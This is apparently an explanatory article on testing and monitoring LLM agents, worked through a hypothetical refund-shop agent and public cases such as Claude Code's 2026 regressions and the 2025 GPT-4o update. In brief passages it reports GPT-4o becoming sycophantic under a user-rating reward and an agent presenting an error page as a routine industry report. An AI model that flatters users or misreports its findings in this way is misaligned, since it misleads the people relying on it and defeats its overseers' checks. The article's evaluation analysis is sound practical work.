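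The agent's own model can also affect the judge's accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions and found that the judges graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Applying the same correction to both models could confidently rank the worse one first. When the shop replaces its agent's model, it should therefore measure the judge's accuracy again on the new model's chats.

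Netflix's system writes short explanations of why it recommends a film or series, and LLM judges check them before viewers see them. Netflix monitors these judges with fresh human labels. According to Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations a week, with extra weight on new titles. An alert goes off if a judge's agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations below the average rater's.

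During a five-week test, no judge crossed that threshold, so Netflix has not yet seen its automatic re-tuning work in production. The people reading the samples still found problems that the agreement figures did not reflect. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared surface-level tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and others met every criterion but were confusing to read. Netflix's experts revise the rating guidelines when such a problem recurs.

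### Staged releases and A/B tests

Teams can also use monitoring to compare two versions of an agent. A staged release, like the gradual switch to a new model described earlier, limits the damage if the new version is bad. An A/B test randomly splits customers, usually into large groups, to measure the difference as quickly as possible.

With 400 chats a day, the shop could expect roughly these delays:

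| Method | Time needed to detect a problem | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Offline suite | Hours, before any customer sees the change | Requests that no task covers |
| Staged release to 5% of chats | About ten days for a fall in success from 90% to 80% | Smaller falls and rare failures |
| A/B test with equal halves | One day for the same fall, nine days for a fall to 87% | The reason for a difference, and changes that affect both versions |
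| Judge on live chats | Hours or days after the first affected customer | Failures that the judge cannot recognise |
| Complaints | Days or weeks | Customers who notice nothing or say nothing |
| Weekly reading | Up to a week, if the sample includes the problem | Rare failures |

The figures for staged releases and A/B tests depend on someone grading each chat correctly. Real outcomes are often rarer, so comparing them takes longer. If 1% of customers normally dispute a charge, detecting a rise to 1.5% takes about 7,700 chats per version, or 39 days.

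An A/B test can measure whether people are better off, which no grader can do. Kong and colleagues regard high offline quality as necessary but not sufficient. They compared Netflix's explanations with no explanation in a test on tens of millions of members. The explanations raised viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and the share of visits in which someone found something to watch by 0.3%, both in relative terms. Netflix considers effects of this size meaningful, but a small company couldn't detect them. The test also doesn't show how much the judges contributed, because no group saw unchecked explanations.

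Replaying old chats is a compromise between offline and live testing. OpenAI's version, Deployment Simulation, keeps the start of a past conversation and has a new model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a test with about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at real usage. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

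The refund shop could replay its own chats before changing a prompt, but only one reply at a time. If the new version leads to a different question for Dana, her recorded answer no longer fits. Replay also uses past requests, so in December it would not have covered January's gift returns.

### Privacy limits

Refund chats contain names, addresses and sometimes other private details, such as an illness that kept a customer from opening a parcel. The shop needs a proper basis for keeping and reading the chats, and for sending them to another company's judge. It should also decide who may read them and for how long. OpenAI notes that AI labs usually cannot share real conversations with outside researchers because they are private.

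Redaction helps by removing personal details before anyone stores or reads a trace. Software can find card numbers fairly reliably, but it may miss a sentence about someone's illness. It can also remove evidence that a reader needs. For example, if it replaces every name with the same placeholder, a reader can't tell that the person asking for Dana's refund was not Dana. Replacing each name with its own invented name throughout the trace would preserve that difference.

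If customers can refuse to have their chats read, the remaining chats may not represent all customers. The shop can still run code checks inside its own systems and count failures without showing anyone the text. These counts can show that handovers have doubled, but usually not why.

### Turning an incident into a test

Suppose Ines returns a scarf that her brother bought her. She gives his name and postcode, and the agent refunds his card, as the policy seems to require. The judge passes the chat. Two days later Ines complains that she got nothing and that her brother now knows she returned his present. The shop can turn the complaint into a permanent test:

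1. Someone reads the trace and decides what should have happened. The policy doesn't mention gifts, so the shop decides that an employee must handle them.
2. A programmer rebuilds the situation in the test database with invented names. The order belongs to someone else, and the customer mentions that the scarf was a gift.
3. The shop runs the unrepaired agent on the task several times. If it usually passes, the task has lost whatever caused the failure.
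4. The shop changes the prompt and runs the whole suite again.
5. The task joins the regression suite, along with an opposite case in which a man returns a scarf he bought for himself and the agent should not involve an employee.

Badagi and colleagues also ask why the existing tests missed the failure. In the shop's tasks, the person chatting was always the buyer, except when a stranger tried to steal Dana's refund. The shop could add a few more tasks in which someone other than the buyer is chatting, such as a parent returning something for a child.

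When the fix is a code change, the shop can test it more precisely with Chronicle, Chawla and Koul's replay software from September 2026. For each model call, tool call or routing decision, the developer chooses whether to return the recorded output or run new code.

One of its six recorded failures is a refund whose amount came from the order number. In the shop's case, that would mean refunding $4,417 on order 4417. The replay returns the model's recorded request for that amount and runs the new `issue_refund`, which should now reject it. The other five failures are:

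- an invoice in the wrong currency
- an order that confused a sum of money with a number of shares, and sold about $190,000 of stock instead of $1,000
- an email to too many people
- a payment to a substituted account
- the deletion of a production file.

The test has to run the tool's code. Chawla and Koul also replayed every step from the record, and that test failed both the faulty and the repaired code because neither version ran. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as altering a comparison or a constant. Chronicle's tests caught 51 of the changes, and the full replay caught none. None of the 141 changes that Chronicle missed let the recorded unsafe action through. Of these, 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and 31 changed only details that the tests deliberately ignored.

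These results show that a recorded failure can become a repeatable test of a particular repair, but not how often Chronicle would catch faults in general, because Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, repairs and tests together and simulated the model. Each recording also covers only one input. For example, the refund repair capped the amount, which blocks a $4,417 refund but would allow an $88 refund on order 88.

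*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes "mock replay", which reverses this method by keeping the recorded tool results and running a new model or prompt. The shop could use it to see whether a new model would also confuse the order number with the price. Mock replay works only if the new model calls the tools for the same information.

### Can monitoring replace the suite?

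If live chats have real customers and real outcomes, a team could reasonably skip the suite, release each change to a few customers and watch what happens. Many teams do something close to this. Pan and colleagues also surveyed teams with deployed agents and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

If the refund shop relies on monitoring a staged release to detect a fall in success from 90% to 80%, about 20 extra customers will have had a bad result by the time the fall is clear. The suite could run 200 trials of each version overnight for about $12, without exposing customers to the new prompt. But it can detect the fall only if its tasks include the kind of request that the new prompt handles badly.

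The case for the suite is stronger when dangers are rare. If a thief tries to get someone else's refund once in 10,000 chats, an attempt will reach a version serving 5% of customers about once every 500 days. With the suite, the team can simulate the attempt 300 times before release.

A team that monitors production still has to decide what a good result is. Netflix needed about 900 labelled explanations before it could use its judges. A team that has labelled that many live sessions already has much of the material for an offline suite.

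The evidence that monitoring works is also thin. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Only nine of those 78 had evaluated it in live production, and 45 reported no formal evaluation. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic journals, including vendors' claims. These findings give a team little reason to depend on monitoring alone, though they don't show that monitoring fails.

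The case for relying on monitoring instead of an evaluation suite is much stronger when a product has heavy traffic and its mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and reverse. If an agent suggests titles for holiday photos, tracking which titles people keep may work better than any suite.

Anthropic recommends using several methods together, like layered slices of Swiss cheese, because one method may catch a failure that another misses. This works only if the methods miss different failures. If the shop uses the same consent judge in its suite and on live chats, and that judge accepts "sounds good" as a yes, the suite and the live monitoring will both pass the same unauthorised refund. A person reading a few random chats each week might notice the mistake.

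## Why do suites miss failures that users notice?

In March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began complaining that it had become less intelligent. At first, neither Anthropic's extensive evaluations nor its own staff's use of the product reproduced the problem. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. Nobody had altered the model's weights. The faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other developers use to build agents, but not the API that the refund agent uses.

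### Three changes to Claude Code

| | Lower reasoning effort | Deleted reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 4 March | 26 March | 16 April |
| Reversed or fixed | 7 April | 10 April | 20 April |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| What checks showed before release | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits | No fault | No regression in several weeks |
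| Why Anthropic missed the harm | It misjudged a trade-off it had measured | Its tests did not reach the faulty state | Its suite was too narrow |

The effort setting controls how long Claude thinks before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team called the new level a "sweet spot" for most users, but many of them disagreed. Anthropic added notices explaining how to raise the setting, but most people kept the default, and after a month the company changed it back. The internal evals did measure a loss of quality from this change, so InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* is too harsh here in concluding that they caught none of the three problems. But the evals couldn't measure how much quality users would give up for a faster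 reply.

The second change was meant to save work when someone returned to an old session. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made an edit. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but a bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made people reach their usage limits faster, because each deletion made the cached conversation unusable.

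This code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff. Two unrelated changes made it harder for staff to reproduce the complaints. One was an experiment with message queues that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even in the public build. Staff took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

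Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case, but they were normal for Willison (2026). He had 11 open the day after Anthropic published its explanation, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final responses. Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7, so users of that model had no earlier version to compare it with. During the investigation, engineers ablated the prompt line by line, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

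Anthropic doesn't report how many trials it ran or how many evaluations showed no drop. With enough evaluations, one score will drop by chance, although the same drop on two models makes chance a less likely explanation. The first suite may also have been too small to detect a three-point drop.

### Why the complaints were hard to read

Each change affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a vague, patchy decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but had trouble distinguishing the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

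Outside measurements didn't settle the matter either. On 6 April, when the lower effort and the deletion bug were both active, StanAngeloff commented in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates* that an independent performance tracker still read "Nominal". A benchmark that starts every task in a new session would never trigger the deletion bug. Others in the discussion had noticed no change, and one thought the excitement of a new model was wearing off.

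Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 of her session files and 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Cherny replied that Claude Code had begun hiding the reasoning in locally stored transcripts, which had probably distorted her analysis. The shift to editing first is stronger evidence than the shallower reasoning, because it doesn't depend on the hidden text.

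The three faults may not explain everything. Cherny also read five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. On the turns where Claude invented details, such as an API version, it had done no reasoning. Cherny suspected that the cause was the feature that lets the model decide how long to think. A Reddit user reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ says the success of that user's workaround confirms that the length limit did harm, but the workaround targeted five problems at once, so we can't tell which one mattered.

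### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Unlike the Claude Code faults, this change came from training, but the case is relevant here because of how OpenAI decided to release the update.

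OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy before and had researchers working on related behaviour, but no evaluation in its release process tracked sycophancy.

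The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the older model that took about 24 hours.

During training, OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably pushed the model towards agreeing with people. Its A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of rating, so if training had taught the model to please people at their own expense, that would have looked like an improvement in the tests. The refund shop could make this mistake without training anything. If it chose between prompts by customers' ratings, it would probably pick one that made the agent refund everyone.

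Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evals and A/B tests over its testers, and OpenAI largely agrees. But OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine, so the case doesn't show that testers' impressions are generally more reliable than evals and A/B tests.

### Missing cases

The length limit and the GPT-4o update both got through because no test in use measured what went wrong. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a set of measurements as blind to a failure if they all stay within their normal range while the system is failing. The blindness is "incidental" if someone could have detected the failure from the available signals but hadn't set up the measurement, and "structural" if those signals contain no trace of it. The blindness to GPT-4o's sycophancy looks incidental, since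 OpenAI had the model's replies and its written guidelines already discouraged such behaviour.

Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Accuracy didn't measure variety, so running more tasks wouldn't have helped. In another of her cases, which resembles the refund agent, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Nothing in the system compared the chatbot's answers with the policy, and a tribunal held the airline liable.

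In Bajaj's collection of 36 public incidents, 53% were silent, meaning that only an audit, a complaint or a manual review revealed them. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary products, because failures that a team catches in an hour rarely reach a court or a newspaper.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Anthropic promised to run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Neither company's account includes later results. There is some reason for doubt, because Anthropic had already promised more sensitive evaluations after the serving faults of 2025, and its evals still didn't initially reproduce the problems users reported in March 2026. But the new faults were in a different part of the product, so they don't show that the earlier remedy failed to catch the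 kind of fault it was meant for.

### Averages that hide a failing group

In Anthropic's tests, medium effort slightly reduced quality and greatly increased speed on most tasks. If 90% of tasks are easy and lose one point each, while the other 10% are hard and lose 20, the average loss is 2.9 points (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20), which a team might accept for the extra speed. But someone who uses the agent only for hard tasks would see a loss of 20 points. Anthropic hasn't said how the loss varied with difficulty, so this is only a possible explanation for the complaints.

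The deletion bug didn't affect people who finished their work in one sitting, but it affected people like Willison much of the time. An average over all sessions would have combined the two groups and obscured the problem, just as the misrouted requests of 2025 barely changed the average for all requests.

One remedy is to give each group its own default. Before the reversal, Cherny said Anthropic would test high effort for Teams and Enterprise customers. The company later restored high effort for everyone and chose an even higher level for Opus 4.7. This removed the cause of the complaint but brought back some of the longer waits, and Anthropic gives no figures on whether users are better off overall.

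The refund shop would do better to compare the two settings slice by slice and decide beforehand how large a loss it will accept in each slice.

### Tests that do not resemble real use

Many Anthropic employees were using versions of Claude Code that customers didn't have. Even on the public version, most of their command-line sessions didn't show the deletion bug. The refund shop has a simpler version of this problem, because its simulated customers answer at once, while Dana might leave to find her card and come back after lunch. To test the effect of such a delay, the shop could move the clock forward two hours mid-trial, then check whether the agent still knows which item she is returning.

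Agents often lose information without any error message. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) classifies bug reports from four open-source projects, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The most common symptom, in 108 reports, was a run that looked normal but produced a wrong result. In one case, the harness summarized a long conversation and left out edits the agent had already made.

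Most test environments also have tools that always work. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents the same faulty tool responses in 120 scenarios, and the number they handled correctly ranged from 77 to 105. All five did worst on faults that produce no error code, where the data was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or missing. When asked for India's current population, three agents took the 2011 census figure from the tool and reported it as current.

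An agent can also turn faulty input into a convincing story. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents 22 silent failures in one agent over eight weeks. In one, a logging bug saved an error page where the agent expected news. The agent wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" and sent it to the user as a routine report. The shop could test for this with a few tasks in which `get_order` returns an error page or last month's copy of Dana's order.

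Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public version. For changes that might reduce quality, it also promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. OpenAI said it might add an "alpha" phase for volunteers. Neither account shows that these measures have prevented a regression. The best later evidence for realistic testing is OpenAI's replay of past conversations, but replaying one reply at a time wouldn't test a session that someone resumes after an hour and continues for many turns.

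### When the measurement itself is broken

A suite with the right cases in a realistic setting can still produce a wrong score because of bugs in the software that runs it. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked the published records of two public leaderboards without running any agents. One of them, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two harnesses. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, scores were 13 points lower in the general-purpose harness than in the one written for the benchmark.

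The benchmark grades a conversation only when it formally ends, for example when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose agent often sent one closing message and quit, so no grader ran and the software recorded a failure. Graders had checked only 51% of that agent's trials, compared with 98% in the other harness. When Liu graded the rest by the same rules, the general-purpose agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared.

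Most of this gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, so the agent may not have served those customers well. On tasks that require a change to the database, the rate rose from 28% to 33%.

A fault like this can also hide a regression. Suppose the refund agent's true success rate falls from 90% to 80%, but the software grades only half of the trials and counts the rest as failures. The shop would see a fall from 45% to 40%, which is half the real fall and much harder to distinguish from chance.

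Liu found three other faults and proposes a check for each:

| Fault | Effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Graders skip conversations that never formally end | Ungraded trials count as failures | Report the share of trials graded |
| Software counts nested model calls twice | Costs are exactly double in 70 of 134 runs | Add up only the outermost calls |
| The grader's actions enter the agent's trace | 68% of 2,334 records include them | Label each action with who took it |
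| New grading software misreads old files | Four scores fall by 59 to 82 points | Fix the grader's version, and compare old and new grades before changing it |

The third fault is worrying because teams rely on traces to check their scores. In 58 records the agent had called no tools, but the trace contained the complete correct sequence of calls. Someone reading one of these traces to learn why the agent had failed would conclude that it had done everything right.

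Caches and exhausted computing resources can also distort scores, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns.

The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed the first three faults within five weeks and added warnings to the site, but the old numbers were still there in November. The fourth fault was in software for τ²-bench, and a volunteer's fix was still waiting for approval. Liu's checks would reveal these faults, but nobody yet knows how many others they would miss. As a more general safeguard, the shop can include a reference solution and a deliberately bad answer in every run. If the bad answer passes, or either one goes ungraded, the shop should fix the software before looking at the agent's score.

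### False confidence or too few tests?

A sceptic could argue that the suites made these releases worse. Anthropic wrote that it "felt confident" about the length limit after weeks without a regression. At OpenAI, good evaluation results helped outweigh the testers' doubts, and a company without those results might have listened to the testers. Adding tests after each incident may not help much either, if the next failure is always one that the tests don't cover.

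Relying on users instead did not work well here. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that service was degraded for seven weeks before Anthropic explained why, and that users assumed during that time that the problem was their own. InfoQ reports that some felt "gaslit" by the company's first response, although Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. Users' reports did prompt the company to look for the faults, as Anthropic acknowledges. But it needed a broader set of evaluations to find that one line of the prompt was lowering quality on two models, which the complaints couldn't show. Users who run agents in automated pipelines may notice nothing until a later step fails.

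These incidents can't be used to estimate how often suites fail, because companies publish postmortems about regressions that reached users, but there is usually no public record of the ones a suite caught before release.

On balance, the cases support broader, more realistic suites more than they support having none. Suitable tests could have revealed the length limit's effect, the deletion bug and GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. More tests probably wouldn't have changed the effort decision, because Anthropic already knew that quality would fall slightly and thought the speed was worth the loss.

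A good score also shouldn't settle an objection about something the suite doesn't measure. OpenAI now says it will block a launch based on testers' judgments even when A/B results look good. A small team could start by turning the objection into a test. If a tester feels that a new version is too agreeable, someone can write 30 conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea, such as quitting a job in anger, and compare how often the old and new versions encourage it. If there is no difference, the team has lost perhaps a day, and it should still ask the tester which replies felt wrong, because the 30 conversations may have missed the problem too.

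## Is a suite worth its cost?

Turning one tester's doubt into 30 test conversations takes perhaps a day, but building a whole suite and keeping it accurate takes far longer. The case for a suite assumes that a team loses less by measuring a change before release than by learning about its faults from users, which is not true for every team.

### What the money buys

Suppose the refund shop changes its agent ten times a month and spends $4,000 a month on its suite of 100 tasks. The figures are invented:

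| Cost | How the shop arrives at it | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and labelling chats | 20 hours from an employee who knows the returns policy, at $40 | $800 |
| Upkeep of tasks, graders and the test copy | 18 hours from a programmer, at $100 | $1,800 |
| Building the first version | 108 hours at $100, spread over 18 months | $600 |
| Model calls | 1,000 trials for each change, at 3 cents | $300 |
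| False alarms | Two a month, each taking a programmer two hours | $400 |
| Delayed releases | Nine good changes, each a day late and worth $11 a day | $100 |
| **Total** | | **$4,000** |

People's time accounts for 90% of this. The model calls are cheap because a refund chat is short. At $5 a trial, the lower of Bhardwaj's two prices for complex agents, the same 10,000 trials would cost $50,000. Running a suite can also delay a team's work. *We need better evals for LLM applications*, an older letter, describes runs on 1,000 examples that took tens of minutes or even hours and slowed every round of experiments.

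Labelling can cost far more than $800. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling data. Better software doesn't remove this work. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Anthropic's Cat Wu says the company has considered building eval tools, but that the main obstacle for customers is the time it takes to write good evals.

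Practitioners' estimates of the time evaluation takes vary widely. Husain has spent 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), but Lenny's Newsletter advertises Husain and Shankar's method as taking 30 minutes a week after the initial setup. The larger figure includes the work of understanding failures, which a team has to do anyway to fix its product, while the smaller one leaves out the setup, which takes much of the time.

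### When the suite breaks even

If a team makes *n* changes a month, a share *h* of them are harmful, and the suite catches a share *d* of those, then it catches *nhd* regressions a month. At a monthly cost of *C*, it breaks even when the average regression would have cost

*C* / (*nhd*).

Suppose one in ten of the shop's changes is harmful and the suite catches 60% of those. It then catches 0.6 regressions a month, so each catch must save at least $4,000 / 0.6, or about $6,700, for the suite to be worth its cost.

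The answer moves a lot with the assumptions. In the shop's budget, $3,200 is fixed and each change adds $80:

| Situation | Changes a month | Harmful | Caught | Monthly cost | Break-even loss per regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10 | 10% | 60% | $4,000 | $6,700 |
| Few changes | 2 | 10% | 60% | $3,360 | $28,000 |
| Many changes | 40 | 10% | 60% | $6,400 | $2,700 |
| Weak suite | 10 | 10% | 20% | $4,000 | $20,000 |
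| Reading outputs, no suite | 10 | 10% | 30% | $200 | $700 |

The last row is for a team that spends 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change, as Husain (2026) advises in *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* If this reading alone catches 30% of regressions, which is a guess, the full suite costs an extra $3,800 a month and catches only 0.3 more regressions a month. Each extra catch would have to save about $12,700 for the suite to break even. A suite is therefore harder to justify for a team that already reads its agent's outputs than for a team that does nothing.

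When the stakes are low, any plausible suite costs more than it saves. If the agent suggested titles for holiday photos and a regression did $200 of damage before someone reversed it, the suite would save only $120 a month.

A suite can prevent only the losses that occur before the shop would have noticed the problem anyway. The 20 bad sessions in the shop's earlier sample cost about $14 each. If the success rate fell from 90% to 80%, 40 more of its 400 daily chats would fail, costing about $570 a day. At that rate, the shop would take 12 days to lose $6,700. If complaints alerted the shop within a week, the suite would not pay for itself on regressions like this one.

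A staged release is a stronger alternative to the suite, because the 20 or so extra bad results before it revealed the same fall would cost only $280. Compared with staging, the suite breaks even only when each failure costs about $330, far more than most of the refund agent's mistakes. But staging would delay each good change by about ten days, and it depends on someone grading the live chats correctly and soon. The team behind one insurance agent in Pan and colleagues' study learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients, so a short trial on live cases would not have been much use.

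The calculation so far counts only regressions, but a suite can also speed up improvements. Wrongly refused returns were costing the shop $1 per chat, or $12,000 a month. The suite showed that the shop's first fix to the prompt was not enough. Without that result, half of the wrong refusals might have continued, at a cost of $6,000 a month. Reading more chats would also have revealed this, but only after more customers had lost valid refunds.

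### Deciding check by check

A team doesn't have to build the whole suite at once. Husain (2025), in *How much of my development budget should I allocate to evals?*, weighs the costs and benefits of each automated check separately. A check that takes a few lines of code is probably worth having, while an LLM judge needs labelled examples and repeated comparison with human judgments. Shankar said on Lenny's Podcast (2025) that she usually has four to seven LLM judges per product, because many failures disappear once the team adds a missing instruction to the prompt.

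Husain recommends starting with error analysis, with one exception for clear rules, such as never mentioning a competitor. The refund shop could make the same exception for a rule against giving refunds to a stranger.

The shop would find it hard to judge the investment from a month's results. With the assumptions above, the suite would catch nothing in 54% of months and 16% of quarters, even when working as expected. Husain (2025), in *How do I justify evaluation time and budget to management?*, recommends keeping a log of every error caught and the harm avoided. The shop should also log the regressions that reached customers, because it can't estimate the share the suite catches without them. Suppose the suite caught seven regressions in a year and missed five. The catch rate would be 58%, with a 95% interval from 32% to 81%, so the break-even loss could be anywhere from about $4,900 to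 $12,500.

### Teams that do without

Of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 75% had no evaluation suite, though one might expect most successful teams to have one if suites were usually worth their cost. Of the five teams that had one, one wrote its tasks from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

The same researchers surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom worked on systems in production or a pilot. Every question was optional, and only 31 of the 86 answered the one about evaluation methods. The often-quoted finding that 74% rely on human review comes from 23 people, and its 95% interval is about 57% to 86%. Respondents could choose several methods. Just over half used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules, so the result doesn't mean people did all the checking.

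Pan and colleagues found their interviewees first through their professional network and then through a wider search. Most of the teams were in the Americas, and some companies couldn't take part because of their own policies. The data are from April to November 2025, and the researchers warn against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The sample also contains only agents that reached users, so it can't show whether abandoned projects were more or less likely to have had a suite.

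Teams without a suite often pay people to check the agent's work instead. In several of the deployments, the agent proposes an action and an expert approves it. If a refund shop employee earning $40 an hour spent two minutes approving the result of each chat, the reviews would cost about $16,000 a month. They might catch more errors than the suite, but they would cost four times as much. In seven of the 20 cases, the team had to rely on expert review while it built its own test set, because its test coverage was incomplete.

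In *AlphaEval*'s survey, 63% of companies had low confidence in model updates. They would probably like better information, but their low confidence doesn't prove that a suite would have been worth buying. Some of their products may be hard to judge. *AlphaEval* also uses the survey to argue for its own method of building tests.

### Was Claude Code built without evaluations?

The best-known argument against suites concerns Claude Code. On Lenny's Podcast, host Lenny Rachitsky recalled one of its lead engineers saying on another podcast that the team did no evals and worked on "vibes". The claim added to a wider argument on Twitter in September 2025, which Ben's Bites' *any model in your cli* summarised at the time. The podcaster Aakash heard from someone who had championed evals at work and whose boss now wanted to know why Claude Code didn't use them.

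An earlier interview with the team supports a narrower claim, that they relied only partly on measurement for one design decision. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, from May 2025, Boris Cherny said that letting Claude run its own searches for relevant code "outperformed everything". He based this on "mostly vibes", along with some internal benchmarks.

Informal testing probably worked for Claude Code, whose developers were also its users. Engineers and researchers across Anthropic soon used it every day, and they could tell a good edit from a bad one. Wu told Willison that new features still go to staff first and reach the public only if enough employees keep using them. Even Ankur Goyal, whose company Braintrust sells evaluation software, told Aakash that engineers who build coding tools have fairly good intuition about what other engineers want.

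Husain and Shankar replied on Lenny's Podcast that Claude Code had benefited from other people's evals, because Anthropic had already tested the underlying models on coding benchmarks. Shankar acknowledged not knowing what the Claude Code team did, but guessed that it tracked usage and passed on employees' complaints, which would be a form of error analysis. Husain thought coding agents were a poor model for other products, because a developer is an expert in the agent's work and uses it all day, while doctors don't spend their days testing a medical assistant for bad advice. He added that many teams who say they use their own product don't use it hard enough to learn much.

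Part of this dispute is about definitions. Shankar counts close use by experts, and even A/B tests, as evals. By that definition almost every team has evals, but that doesn't help a team decide whether to build a suite. Chaves, in *Are evals dead?*, instead asks whether a team should write its evals down. Claude Code's early success is evidence that an agent can get a long way with very few written evals.

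Anthropic's later account is consistent with this. The Claude Code team began by making quick changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. It then added evals for narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, and later for complex ones such as over-engineering. By July 2026 it was running a set of external evals and a larger set of internal ones. It was also writing tests for habits that annoy people, such as telling them to go to sleep or stopping after two of five steps to ask whether to continue. According to Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar, it took "a bunch of evals" to work out an 80% shorter system prompt for the newest models.

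Wu does not claim complete confidence in the results, and the regressions of spring 2026 show why. The history suggests that the team found suites worth adding as the product grew, but not that it should have built them first. Claude Code's popularity doesn't establish whether a suite is worth building. Rachitsky pointed out that people had treated it as proof that evals were unnecessary, then began praising Codex, whose makers at OpenAI strongly favour evals.

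### What critics recommend instead

The critics mostly recommend smaller suites rather than none. Raindrop's *Thoughts on Evals* argues that live problems matter more than a list of known failures. It recommends using about 100 test cases, as many as the refund shop has, to prevent known problems, and then releasing to a small group of users. Raindrop also writes that it needs evals to change its own product without breaking it.

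As an alternative to a suite, Raindrop suggests sending 1% of users to a new model and watching for signs of frustration. With millions of events, that could give an answer within hours, but at the refund shop 1% is only four chats a day, which is too few for a quick answer.

In Hacktrace's *Evals are a scam. And we're being gaslit into believing they aren't*, the founder of AgentOps goes further and argues that most AI teams need logging, quality assurance and taste. One example is a video-editing company whose experienced editors all disagreed about what counted as a good edit. Such disagreement is a serious problem for any suite, because inconsistent labels make a poor standard. But Descript, which also makes a video-editing agent, found three broad criteria it could use. The founder mainly objects to generic software that is supposed to define quality for someone else's product, and concludes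 that the best way to build evals is to do it yourself.

Most participants have something to sell:

| Participant | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Husain and Shankar | Start with error analysis, then automate selected checks | A paid course, the highest-grossing on its platform; Husain also consults |
| Anthropic | Build a suite early | Sells models, which customers with suites can adopt faster |
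| Goyal | Evals matter more than A/B tests | Runs Braintrust, which sells evaluation software |
| Chaves | The right amount depends on the product | Works for LangWatch, which sells evaluation tools |
| Raindrop | Run a small suite, then monitor | Sells monitoring |
| Hacktrace | Most products don't need evals | Its author's start-up raised money to sell evals |

These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but admissions that go against a source's interests deserve extra weight. Examples are Raindrop's admission that it depends on its own evals and Anthropic's statement that teams can get "surprisingly far" at first with manual testing and intuition.

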